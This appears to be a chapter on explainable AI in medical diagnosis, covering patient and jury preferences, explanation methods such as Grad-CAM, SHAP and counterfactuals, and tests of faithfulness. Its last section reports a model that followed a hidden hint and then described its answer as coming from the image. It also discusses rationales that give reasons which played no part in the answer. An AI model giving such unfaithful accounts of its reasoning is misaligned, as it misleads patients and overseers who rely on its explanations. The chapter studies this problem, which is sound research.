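A *citizens' jury* gives a small group several days to hear experts, question them, argue and vote, whereas people taking a conjoint survey make many quick choices knowing only what is on the screen. For the juries that van der Veer and colleagues studied, the organisers picked 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry from 451 applicants. They matched the jurors to the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and attitudes to automation. At the start, 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable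 with letting machines make more decisions without human intervention.

The jurors compared three systems in four cases, two from health care and two from elsewhere. Their votes were as follows:

| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: as accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
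| C: more accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The votes outside health care were mixed, though Hekler and Buettner describe the preferences there as the opposite of those within health care. Most jurors chose system B, the compromise, for recruitment, and no system won a majority in criminal justice. The recruitment result came mainly from Coventry, where 14 of 18 jurors voted for system B, while jurors in Manchester split evenly between all three systems.

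In the stroke case, the jurors said that accurate diagnosis saves lives and that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors identified the stroke. In the kidney case, one juror compared a match to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won". But a patient who did not get the kidney may want to contest the ranking. Another juror saw this problem and pointed out that the data would favour people already in better health.

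In the other two cases, jurors wanted explanations that could help a rejected applicant improve or show an offender what to work on. Accuracy mattered less in recruitment because jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job. They also worried more about biased data in these two cases than in the stroke case.

Jurors valued an explanation when the person affected could act on it or when they suspected unfairness. Both conditions occur in medicine, so the dividing line may not be between health care and everything else. Some jurors who chose system B for stroke thought an explanation could help a patient avoid another stroke. The woman with the mole has more to do than a stroke patient in an emergency room, since she has to decide whether to see a doctor at all.

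Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison between domains. In the health cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from applicants or offenders. An applicant rejected by a machine without a reason might have moved the votes further towards explanation, and a victim of a repeat offender might have moved them towards accuracy.

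### How much accuracy an explanation costs

The jurors had to trade accuracy against explanation, because the organisers had designed the three systems so that more of one always meant less of the other. In the dermatology survey the two varied separately, so a patient could find a system that offered both. The type of explanation also differed. The best explanation available to patients was a display of criteria and image regions, while the jurors could choose a system whose reasoning someone could trace from start to finish. Every option in the dermatology survey kept a doctor in the process, but the jurors were considering automated decisions. Five days of evidence may also have changed some jurors' minds, although the votes do not show how many.

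Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, also asked people to choose, on a much larger scale. Between February and November 2023 they surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, with questionnaires in 26 languages. Staff handed these out or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms, and about half came from radiology departments. One question asked patients to suppose that an AI makes a diagnosis, and offered two options:

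- "a high degree of accuracy", with a decision path that is clearly comprehensible;
- "a higher accuracy", with a decision path that is not comprehensible.

Of the 12,563 respondents, 70.2% chose the comprehensible system. The share was almost the same in the Global North (70.6%) and the Global South (69.4%), but it varied by continent, from 62.8% in Asia to 80.8% in South America.

Busch and colleagues conclude that patients prefer explainable AI even if it is less accurate, but their wording doesn't specify how much less. If the unexplained system is 1 percentage point more accurate, choosing the explained one means 10 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If the gap is 20 points, it means 200 more. The phrase "a high degree of accuracy" suggests that the gap is small and the explained system is safe, whereas the jurors' system A was worse than a human expert. The same person could therefore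 reasonably choose the comprehensible system as a patient and system C as a juror.

To measure how much people value an explanation, researchers would have to vary d and find the point at which people switch. Neither Busch and colleagues nor the juries did this. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey by Benda and colleagues that comes closer. In it, 76.6% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplained system that was 90% accurate, and 57.8% were still uncomfortable with one that was more than 98% accurate.

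The hospital survey has the usual limits of a convenience sample, since it reached only people who were in the building and willing to fill in a form. About 72% of the patients said they knew little or nothing about AI. They can still say whether they want AI to give reasons, but most had probably never seen an AI explanation and had to imagine what a good one would look like.

Doctors' answers also change when explanation means giving up accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it. The dermatologists, who had to weigh the two against each other, put accuracy first.

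### Questions about the system

Focus groups show why people hold a view, but not how common it is. For *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, Karger (2026) led seven focus groups with 34 patients in western Germany between November 2022 and June 2023. She asked them to imagine that a doctor suspected a serious illness, such as multiple sclerosis, and wanted an MRI scan. She then asked whether they would choose a radiologist who uses AI and whether they would trust the AI's diagnosis.

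About half the patients would accept an unexplained diagnosis if the system had proved better than the alternatives. One said of the technical side, "I don't care, as long as it works." The rest wanted someone to be able to reconstruct how the AI had reached its result, because otherwise they could not trust the diagnosis, clear up a mistake or establish who was responsible for it.

Only one of those reasons is about trust. A patient who trusts a system may still want someone to be able to investigate if it fails, just as airline passengers want flight recorders without planning to read the data. An explanation for that purpose has to be faithful and accessible to investigators, but it doesn't have to be given to the patient.

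The two groups agreed on much else. All participants wanted to know when AI was in use. They felt unable to judge its quality themselves, and wanted developers to disclose how accurate it was and what kinds of data they had trained it on. All but three would choose a practice that used AI, as long as doctors still interpreted the findings and made the final diagnosis. If the doctor and the AI disagreed, most would seek a third opinion, which is a practical way to contest a diagnosis.

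These patients were unusually well educated, with 30 of the 34 holding the school-leaving certificate that gives access to German universities. Many were recruited through patient organisations, and as a group they were comfortable with technology. People who find health information hard to follow might want different explanations.

Much of what Karger's patients asked for is information about the system in general, which a company could print on a label. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested such labels on 340 US patients. The imaginary product was a smartwatch and phone app that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Earlier interviews and other research with patients and clinicians had produced eight items for the label:

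- privacy and security of data
- performance
- added value over usual care
- approval by a regulator
- endorsement by experts
- limits on where the device works
- safety
- oversight by a health professional

Each patient first compared 16 pairs of labels, saying which device they would trust and accept, and then rated four labels one at a time. The four items that made the most difference were regulatory approval, high performance, professional oversight and added value. In the paired choices, each raised the likelihood of trust by 14% to 19% and of acceptance by 13% to 18%.

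Data privacy and safety were less influential in the study by Zhu and colleagues, which compared an opt-in privacy policy with an opt-out one, and a proactive safety plan with a reactive one. Patients cared little about which version they got, but they may still care about having privacy and safety protections. Removing privacy protection altogether might have mattered a great deal to them.

None of the eight items explains an individual result, partly because the company writes the label before anyone uses the watch. We therefore can't tell from the study whether patients would want reasons for a warning. The study does show that patients look for evidence that someone competent has checked the device. Information about oversight, approval and added value made them more likely to feel that they had all the information they needed. That might be reasonable for someone deciding whether to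 buy the watch, but after a warning she would also need to know how often such warnings are false and how soon to see a doctor.

### From wanting to needing

A patient needs an explanation if, without it, she would make a worse decision or be unable to exercise one of her rights. What she says she wants is only weak evidence of what she needs, because she may not know which facts would help. For example, a woman whose mole is assessed by AI may ask what looked suspicious in the picture but not think to ask how often such assessments are right.

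A patient may also prefer an explanation that helps her less than another would. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, notes that the kind of explanation people prefer may differ from the kind that is effective. It cites an experiment on self-driving cars in which some participants were told why the car had done one thing instead of another. They understood the car no better than participants who got an ordinary "why" explanation, but they were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. A general question about preferences would miss that difference because it doesn't specify what the explanation is for.

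The patients surveyed in 43 countries chose a decision path that is "clearly comprehensible". A vision-and-language model instead supplies a written rationale, which can be easy to read without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The 70.2% figure therefore does not support adding rationales to medical chatbots. Experiments are needed to test whether patients understand such explanations and whether they make better decisions with them.

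Stated preferences are better evidence of whether patients would refuse a system than of whether explanations improve decisions. If four in ten skin patients would reject a system that neither they nor their doctor can understand, those patients won't benefit from its accuracy, whether or not their reasons are sound. Hospitals have to take that into account even if explanations turn out not to improve anyone's decisions.

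Preferences also matter to public policy, because how much accuracy a health service should give up for openness depends partly on values. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a blanket right to an explanation may not match what citizens want or what is best for them, and they favour rules that differ by domain. Their findings informed guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute.

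The votes support that conclusion only where an explanation reduces accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones, and suggest that developers could show the results of both. Post hoc explanations don't reduce the model's accuracy. Even in the kidney case, where 33 of 36 jurors chose the system without explanations, 13 thought it at least fairly important that a patient get one. If a hospital can give patients an honest explanation when they ask, without making anyone else's diagnosis less accurate, the majority's vote is no reason to refuse.

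## The formats of explanation and how each is produced

How a hospital or an app produces an explanation determines whether it can give a patient an honest one. Some formats use the model's internal numbers, some rerun the model on an altered input, and some come from a text generator with no access to the computation it describes.

Most formats were designed for image classifiers, networks that give a number to each diagnosis on a fixed list. Suppose the woman with the mole also has a skin app whose classifier chooses between melanoma and harmless mole, and it returns "melanoma, 0.80". *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up. Lay people judged photographs of moles with the help of a classifier and one of four displays: the answer with a confidence score, a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

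### Confidence score

The final step of most classifiers, called softmax, turns raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If diagnosis c has the raw score y_c, its confidence score is

p_c = exp(y_c) ÷ (sum of exp(y_j) over all diagnoses j).

With raw scores of 2.4 for melanoma and 1.0 for a harmless mole, the formula gives 11.0 ÷ (11.0 + 2.7), or 0.80.

The woman will probably take this number as the answer to "How sure is it?", and it may mislead her. A classifier with two outputs must give them scores that add up to 1, even if the photograph shows a wart or a coffee stain. The score also depends on how common melanoma was among the training images. In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 3,578 images, 18% of them melanomas. Suppose the app's classifier learned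 from the same mix, and 80% of the images in that mix with a score of 0.80 are melanomas. The odds of melanoma are 0.22:1 before the classifier scores an image and 4:1 after a score of 0.80, so the evidence in the picture multiplies them by about 18. If only one photographed mole in 100 is a melanoma, as in the earlier example, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to about 18:99, which is a chance of about 15%, although the screen still shows 0.80.

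A chatbot has no such score for a diagnosis. She can ask it for a percentage, but that percentage is also generated text. Some systems score the reasoning instead. *MedXplain-VQA* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about microscope images of tissue and averages the confidence scores of six reasoning steps, typically getting 83% to 87%. This average doesn't measure how often the answers are right. The printed formula contains an error, since it would give 5.1 for six steps at 0.85 each, instead of 0.85.

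Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't explain the result. It can help the woman decide how soon to see a doctor, but it doesn't show whether the mole's border affected the result.

### Heat map

Xu and colleagues cite a survey that found Grad-CAM heat maps and similar-image retrieval were the two most common explanation techniques in dermatology. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter in the last scanning layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. One filter might respond to ragged edges and another to smooth brown skin.

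Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, then adds up the weighted feature maps:

α_k^c = (1/Z) × Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c × A^k)

The symbols mean the following:

- c is the diagnosis to explain, here melanoma.
- y^c is its raw score, before softmax.
- A^k is the feature map of filter k, and A^k_ij is the number in row i and column j of that map.
- ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij is the gradient, the rate at which the melanoma score would rise if that number rose slightly.
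- Z is the number of cells in the map, so α_k^c is the average gradient, which serves as the filter's weight.
- Σ means "add up", over rows and columns in the first line and over filters in the second.
- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.
- L^c is the finished heat map, which software stretches to the size of the photograph and colours.

Suppose the ragged-edge filter has a weight of 0.5 and the smooth-brown filter a weight of −0.2. In a cell on the mole's border, the filters output 2 and 1, so the cell gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 and appears hot. In a cell at the centre, they output 0.2 and 3, so the cell gets 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.5, which ReLU changes to zero.

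The map therefore omits evidence against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those places probably belong to some other category, and they found that maps that kept them were worse at locating the object. Dropping them makes sense for a photograph with a cat in one corner and a dog in another, but in the mole photograph, evidence for and against melanoma comes from the same object. The woman sees the highlighted border, but not that the smooth centre lowered the score. To learn why the output wasn't "harmless mole", she would need at least a second map for that diagnosis.

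The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. In one of their examples, the heat map locates a cat easily but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They had to combine it with a finer method to bring out the stripes.

Current vision-and-language models usually process images with transformers, which have patch vectors instead of feature maps, so producing a Grad-CAM map requires choosing a substitute for the feature maps A^k. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six candidates within a single transformer layer. Two teams could therefore produce different maps of the same mole from the same model and call both of them Grad-CAM. Wall, Wang and colleagues also examined 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or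 a close relative to such models, and most did not fully explain how. The choice of layer also matters, because patch vectors take in more information from the rest of the image with each layer. If a map from a late layer highlights the mole's border, that is weaker evidence that the border itself mattered.

With a chatbot, the team must also decide what to use as y^c. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) adds up the output scores for the answer and draws one map. In a reply such as "Possibly melanoma, because the border is irregular", that would mix the evidence for "melanoma" with the evidence for "because". *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws a separate map for each word. Li and colleagues found that earlier words affect later maps. In one picture, the map for "fork" also lit up because the model had already written "plate". Their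 method corrects each map by subtracting a blend of the earlier words' maps, with more weight on closely related words. Without this correction, the map for "border" in the mole reply could contain leftovers from "melanoma". Li and colleagues judged their maps by how well they overlapped with outlines of the named objects, which they say tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Factor weights

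*Occlusion* measures the effect of a part of the input by hiding it and running the model again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how the output changed. With a Pomeranian's face covered and a ball still visible, the network's output changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". The weight of part i is

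f(x) − f(x with part i hidden),

where x is the input and f(x) is the model's score for it.

Suppose the app hides parts of the woman's mole in this way:

| Input | Melanoma score | Weight of the hidden part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.80 | |
| Border covered | 0.45 | 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 |
| Centre covered | 0.75 | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 |

By this measure the border mattered seven times as much as the centre. The method also works on words. The woman could delete "my father died of melanoma" from her message to the chatbot, ask again in a new conversation and compare the replies. Chatbots can give different replies to identical messages, so she would have to repeat the comparison several times.

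The weights in the table don't show how border and centre work together. Suppose covering both lowers the score to 0.20. Together they then account for 0.60, but their separate weights add up to only 0.40. This happens because the two parts are partly interchangeable as evidence, so when the app covers only one, the other keeps the score up.

*SHAP* solves this problem with a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among players who cooperated. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as players and the output as the prize. The method uncovers the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part adds:

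| Order of uncovering | Border adds | Centre adds |
|---|---|---|
| Border, then centre | 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 |
| Centre, then border | 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Average (SHAP weight) | 0.45 | 0.15 |

These weights add up to 0.60, exactly the difference between the covered and the uncovered mole. For any number of parts M, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)].

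Here φ_i is the weight of part i, S ranges over every set of parts that excludes i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the score with only those parts visible. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these weights meet three conditions: they add up to the output, a missing part gets zero, and a part's weight never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more. Calculating the weights exactly requires running the model on every combination of parts, which takes four runs for two parts, more than a million for 20, and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 patches of a small photograph. In practice, software estimates the weights from a sample of combinations.

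Both kinds of weight are easy to misread. A SHAP weight of 0.45 for the border doesn't mean that covering the border lowers the score by 0.45. The actual drop is 0.35. Occlusion weights do give the actual drop, but they can add up to more than the whole score. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods to explain QCancer, a British calculator of cancer risk. One invented patient, a 65-year-old woman, has a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. The occlusion explanation attributes 30.8 percentage points of this to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to indigestion. The six factors listed add up to 108 points, more than three times her risk. The total is so high because her risk factors reinforce one another, so removing any of the main ones removes much of the risk.

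Every weight also depends on what the method puts in place of the hidden part. Rago and colleagues compare their patient with a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker, so the weight for her age is the effect of being 65 instead of 40. Part of a photograph has no equally obvious replacement. If the app covers the mole's border with a grey ring, the ring creates a new, sharp edge that may affect the score.

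*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compared several ways of hiding objects in an image from chatbots. Covering only an object's exact shape left a silhouette that could still reveal what it was, while a plain rectangle often hid parts of neighbouring objects. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the paper's method ranked the object that the question was about first in 53% of cases with plain rectangles, and in 61% with rectangles that left neighbouring objects visible.

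A chatbot gives no score, so PixelSHAP turns the chatbot's replies into vectors and measures how similar each new reply is to the original. It therefore works on commercial models whose internal numbers are secret. But similarity is a rough substitute for a score. "Probably melanoma" and "probably not melanoma" may be measured as similar, although they would lead the woman to opposite decisions.

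### Similar-case retrieval

Instead of pointing to parts of the photograph, an app can show the woman other people's moles. Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, built such a system for dermatologists. A network converts each image into a vector of 1,792 numbers, and the system compares the new vector with those of images whose diagnoses are known. It uses cosine similarity:

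similarity(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and |A| and |B| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 for the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). The distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the system displays the six closest images with their true diagnoses.

If the woman saw four melanomas and two harmless moles, she would learn that the network's evidence was mixed. She could also compare her mole with both groups, which no heat map allows. When Gassner and colleagues tested the system on melanomas, an average of 69% of the six retrieved images were also melanomas, so about two showed another kind of lesion. For ordinary moles, the average match was 95%.

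Xu and colleagues instead showed only similar images with the label that the classifier had predicted. Under this rule, an app that predicts "melanoma" shows only melanomas and skips harmless moles, however similar they are. The woman would see the same kind of display whether the images most similar to hers were all melanomas or nearly all harmless moles. The display therefore cannot show when the prediction is doubtful, and every image supports the prediction even when it is wrong.

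Neither kind of retrieval explains why the images are close. The vectors may record lighting, hair or skin tone as well as the shape of the mole. To reduce this problem, Gassner and colleagues computed a map of the pixels that influenced the network, then retrained the network with the map as a fourth channel beside the three colour channels. The average share of the six retrieved images with the correct diagnosis rose from 65% to 81%. However, the dermatologists in the study did not see the maps and still had to guess what the images had in common.

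### Written rationale

Chatbots explain themselves in text, and the same paragraph can come about in three ways that a reader cannot tell apart on the screen.

In a *self-account*, the model answers first and explains afterwards, as the chatbot did when the woman asked "Why?" It generates the text from

p(rationale | image, question, answer).

If the chatbot had first replied "harmless mole", the same photograph might have led to a paragraph about its even colour.

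In a *step-by-step text*, the model writes its reasoning first and then generates the answer from

p(answer | image, question, steps).

Unlike a self-account, step-by-step text can help produce the answer, because a sentence such as "the border is ragged" makes "melanoma" a more likely word later on. But the image also affects the answer directly, and the model might have given the same answer after different steps or none. Only tests on the model can show whether the steps influenced the answer.

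A *second-model text* is written by a model that took no part in the decision. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a classifier chose the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, an older vision-and-language model from OpenAI, wrote the reasons. GPT-4V had the classifier's answer but no access to its computation, so at best the text describes the mole correctly. In one case, the classifier labelled a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma. GPT-4V supported the error with the standard criteria for symmetry, colour and border, and wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely invented signs and more often cited criteria that the mole met only in part or that were hard to see in the photograph.

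Measurements can keep a second model closer to the facts. The system that Zheng and colleagues built outlines the lesion and calculates three of the usual warning signs:

- *Asymmetry:* it compares the image with its mirror image and divides the total difference by the area of the lesion.
- *Border:* it averages the curvature along the outline.
- *Colour:* it calculates how widely hue, saturation and brightness vary.

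The system sorts the results into five levels of severity and adds descriptive phrases chosen by a model that matches images to text. A language model, DeepSeek, then writes the report. If the report describes the mole as severely asymmetrical, anyone with the software can check the measurement. That check doesn't show whether asymmetry led to the diagnosis, because the classifier works from an image vector. Zheng and colleagues trained that vector to agree with the measurements, which strengthens the connection between the measurements and the diagnosis but doesn't establish it for a particular mole.

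*MorphoSHAP* (2026) does not use a language model. It adds up the SHAP weights for each type of shape in the image, picks up to three shapes that contributed most, and fills in a fixed phrase with a size and a geometry. The text therefore cannot contain a reason that is not in the weights, but any fault in the weights carries over to it. The phrase "large round structure" would also mean little to the woman.

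Only text can address all seven of her questions, including those about the disease and the next step. But one fluent paragraph can mix medical facts that she can look up with claims about why the model gave its answer, which she cannot check.

### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation answers "What would change the answer?" by finding an altered input x′ that is as close as possible to the original x but gets a different output:

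minimise distance(x, x′), subject to output(x′) ≠ output(x).

Counterfactuals work well when the inputs have names, such as heart rate. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, tested them for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. In one example, which a nurse can read in a few seconds, the patient would have dropped out of the highest-risk group with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure.

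A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which has a name. The usual measure of distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the app changes every number by 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would notice, the distance is √(150,528 × 2²), or about 776. If it instead repaints 300 pixels to smooth the mole's border, changing each of their three colour values by 60, the distance is √(900 × 60²), or 1,800. If both changes flip the output, the invisible one counts as smaller and becomes the explanation, although it tells the woman nothing. The result is an adversarial example, an image with changes that mean nothing to a person but alter a model's output. *Using Deep Image Priors to Generate Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that a conventional search on images of real skin lesions returned adversarial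 examples instead of changes that a person could interpret.

The remedy is to allow only changes that produce a realistic picture. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) does this with an image generator. The method learns an artificial word for each of the classifier's categories, converts the photograph into noise, and regenerates it using the word for the other category. The woman would see her mole redrawn as one the classifier labels harmless. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) marks the changes on the original picture, with red for what to erase and blue for what to add.

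Even with a realistic picture, she can't tell which change flipped the output if the redrawn mole has a smoother border, a paler centre and slightly different lighting. There may also be many realistic pictures that flip the output, and which is closest to the original depends on how the developer measures distance.

Counterfactuals can help explain a reassuring result. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that explanations which locate a tumour by masking parts of a scan are less useful when the classifier has found no tumour. A counterfactual can show what the classifier would have flagged. If the app had called the woman's mole harmless, a counterfactual image could show her which changes to look out for, provided the classifier responds to the same signs as a dermatologist.

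### Marked image with text

This format links each phrase of an explanation to a place in the picture. The words "irregular border" would come with an outline around the ragged part of the edge, and "uneven colour" with a mark on the dark patch. The woman could then check each phrase against her own skin.

How much such a display reveals about the model depends on how the system makes the connection. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a melanoma system, published by Chanda and colleagues in 2024, that comes close to the ideal. Its network learned from experts' annotations to detect individual characteristics of a lesion and infer the diagnosis from them. Each characteristic it detects appears as text with a region taken from a Grad-CAM map, so every phrase corresponds to something the network output.

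Newer systems that use language models often have a looser connection between the explanation and the model that gives the answer. In the system by Nguyen and colleagues, one model answers the question, and Grad-CAM produces a heat map. Software keeps the parts of the map above a quarter of its maximum, discards tiny fragments, draws boxes around the strongest regions (at most five), and enlarges each box by 12%. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives the image, the heat map, the boxes and the first model's answer, and writes an explanation of about 57 words. The boxes carry some information about the first model, but a phrase about a box is Gemini's description of that region, not a record of what the first model detected there.

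*MEDIC-AD* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-and-language model for scans and X-rays that adds a heat map to its answer. A separate component generates the map, instead of it being computed from gradients of the answer. This component was trained on images with marked lesions, and takes as input the image features and a set of vectors that represent abnormalities. The language model also receives those vectors, so the map and text share some evidence. But the text is not an input to the map, which would look the same if the language model had written "no abnormality" about the same features. The map is useful for showing where the lesion seems to be, but it doesn't show what produced the text.

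*MelanomaNet* (2025) combines a heat map with scores for the A-to-E warning signs of melanoma. The map shows which regions influenced the output, and the scores estimate how much a concept such as uneven colour did. Displaying the two together doesn't alone show which region belongs to which concept. A single photograph also can't show the "E", evolution. *SketchXplain* (2026) uses a simpler picture, a sketch, to convey the first four signs to people without medical training.

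Even if the display links every word to the right region, it only helps the woman find the place. Unlike a dermatologist, she doesn't know how uneven the border of a harmless mole can be.

### The formats compared

Effort here means what a lay reader has to do to get an answer from the display.

| Format | Question it answers | Effort asked of the reader | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How sure is it? | Low to read, high to interpret, because the meaning depends on how common the disease is | The score is too high for the people who use the app |
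| Heat map | Where in the picture was the evidence for this output? | Moderate: guess which feature of the hot region mattered | It marks a place without the reason and leaves out evidence against the diagnosis |
| Factor weights | How much did each part contribute? | High: know what the comparison is and what the numbers add up to | The result changes with the way the method hides a part |
| Similar cases | Which known cases does the model treat as close? | Moderate: compare several images by eye | The display shows only cases with the predicted label, or the images match in lighting rather than disease |
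| Written rationale | Potentially any of the seven questions | Low to read, high to check | It gives convincing reasons for a wrong answer, or reasons that had no part in the answer |
| Counterfactual | What would change the answer? | Low for named measurements, high for images | The change is invisible, or several things change at once |
| Marked image with text | Which visible sign supports the answer, and where is it? | Moderate: match each phrase to its region and judge the sign | Words and marks come from different models |

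## Whether an explanation reports what the model relied on

A written rationale can describe evidence that isn't in the picture. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed a small vision-and-language model a purple eight-sided shape and asked for its colour. The model answered correctly. When they added a hint in favour of "red", it answered "red" and described red as the colour in the picture, without mentioning the hint.

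Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Transparent AI* that explanations of simpler models can also be plausible without being faithful, but they think the size and design of language models make the problem worse.

Someone who sends a photograph expects the explanation to describe it, but a model can write such a description from the words of the question alone. If the model answered "Possibly melanoma" because of the woman's remark about her father, but its explanation cited an irregular border, she would wrongly think the answer came from her photograph.

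Step-by-step reasoning about a picture is faithful only if the picture affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer. Either condition can fail while the other holds, so researchers need a test for each.

### Agarwal's three principles

In Agarwal's pneumonia example above, separate displays for the X-ray and the note made the X-ray appear to matter, although the model had not used it. He argues that the field should stop relying on such paired displays. They can't show that one input made the other irrelevant, or that a region of the image mattered only because of something in the text.

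He proposes three principles for a better explanation. In his notation, f(x) is the model's output for the whole input x, and x₋ₘ is the same input with one part, m, replaced by a neutral stand-in such as a blank image or empty text.

The first principle, *Granger modality influence*, requires the explanation to respond when an input matters:

Δfₘ = |f(x) − f(x₋ₘ)|

ΔEₘ ≥ αₘ × Δfₘ − βₘ

Δfₘ is how much the output changes when input m is removed, and ΔEₘ is how much the explanation for that input changes. The constant αₘ sets how much the explanation must change relative to the output, and βₘ is the shortfall allowed. If blanking the woman's photograph lowers the melanoma score from 0.80 to 0.20, Δfₘ is 0.60. With αₘ = 1 and βₘ = 0.10, the explanation for the photograph must change by at least 0.50.

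Agarwal intends this rule to catch explanations that overstate or understate an input's role, but the inequality sets only a minimum for how much the explanation must change. In the pneumonia example, Δfₘ for the X-ray is zero, so the explanation doesn't have to change. A heat map that highlights the lungs on the real X-ray and goes dark on a blank one therefore passes, even though it is the kind of misleading display he objects to. The rule also needs a maximum, so that the explanation can change only a little when the output changes only a little.

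The second principle, *synergistic faithfulness*, uses two tests. The output should stay nearly the same when researchers keep only what the explanation highlights, and change substantially when they remove only the highlighted parts. A correct explanation can fail the removal test when both inputs carry the same evidence. If the photograph shows that the mole is large and the woman's message mentions its size, removing either one may not change the output, even though the model used both.

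The third principle, *unified stability*, requires that an explanation barely change when the input is altered slightly without affecting its meaning. In Agarwal's example, a slight alteration to a photograph of a white dog beside a bicycle left the model's caption unchanged, but "memes" now scored higher than "puppy" and "labrador" in the list of concepts meant to explain the caption.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a heat map that always highlights the centre of the picture stays the same whatever the model relied on. Stable answers can also mislead. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that the medical model MedGemma-27B gave consistent answers when researchers reworded the questions. However, 84% to 89% of its answers stayed the same without the image, so some of that consistency may come from relying on the text.

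### Dividing credit between image and text

The Shapley method, which the SHAP weights above used to divide credit between parts of a photograph, can also divide it between a photograph and a message. Suppose a model gives these melanoma scores:

| What the model receives | Melanoma score |
|---|---|
| Neither image nor text | 0.10 |
| Image alone | 0.50 |
| Text alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The image adds 0.40 if it comes first (0.50 − 0.10) and 0.60 if it comes after the text (0.90 − 0.30), so its share is the average, 0.50. The text adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its share is 0.30. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.80.

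Neither share shows how the inputs work together. On their own, the image adds 0.40 and the text 0.20, which makes 0.60. The remaining 0.20 is the interaction:

0.90 − 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.20

The interaction appears only when the model has both the image and the text. For example, a message saying that the mole has doubled in size since spring can make a dark patch in the photograph more alarming. The Shapley method gives half of the interaction to each input. If the image alone had scored 0.60 and the text alone 0.40, the shares would still be 0.50 and 0.30, but the interaction would be zero. If an app reported only the shares, users could not tell whether the model had interpreted the image and text together or just added up their separate effects.

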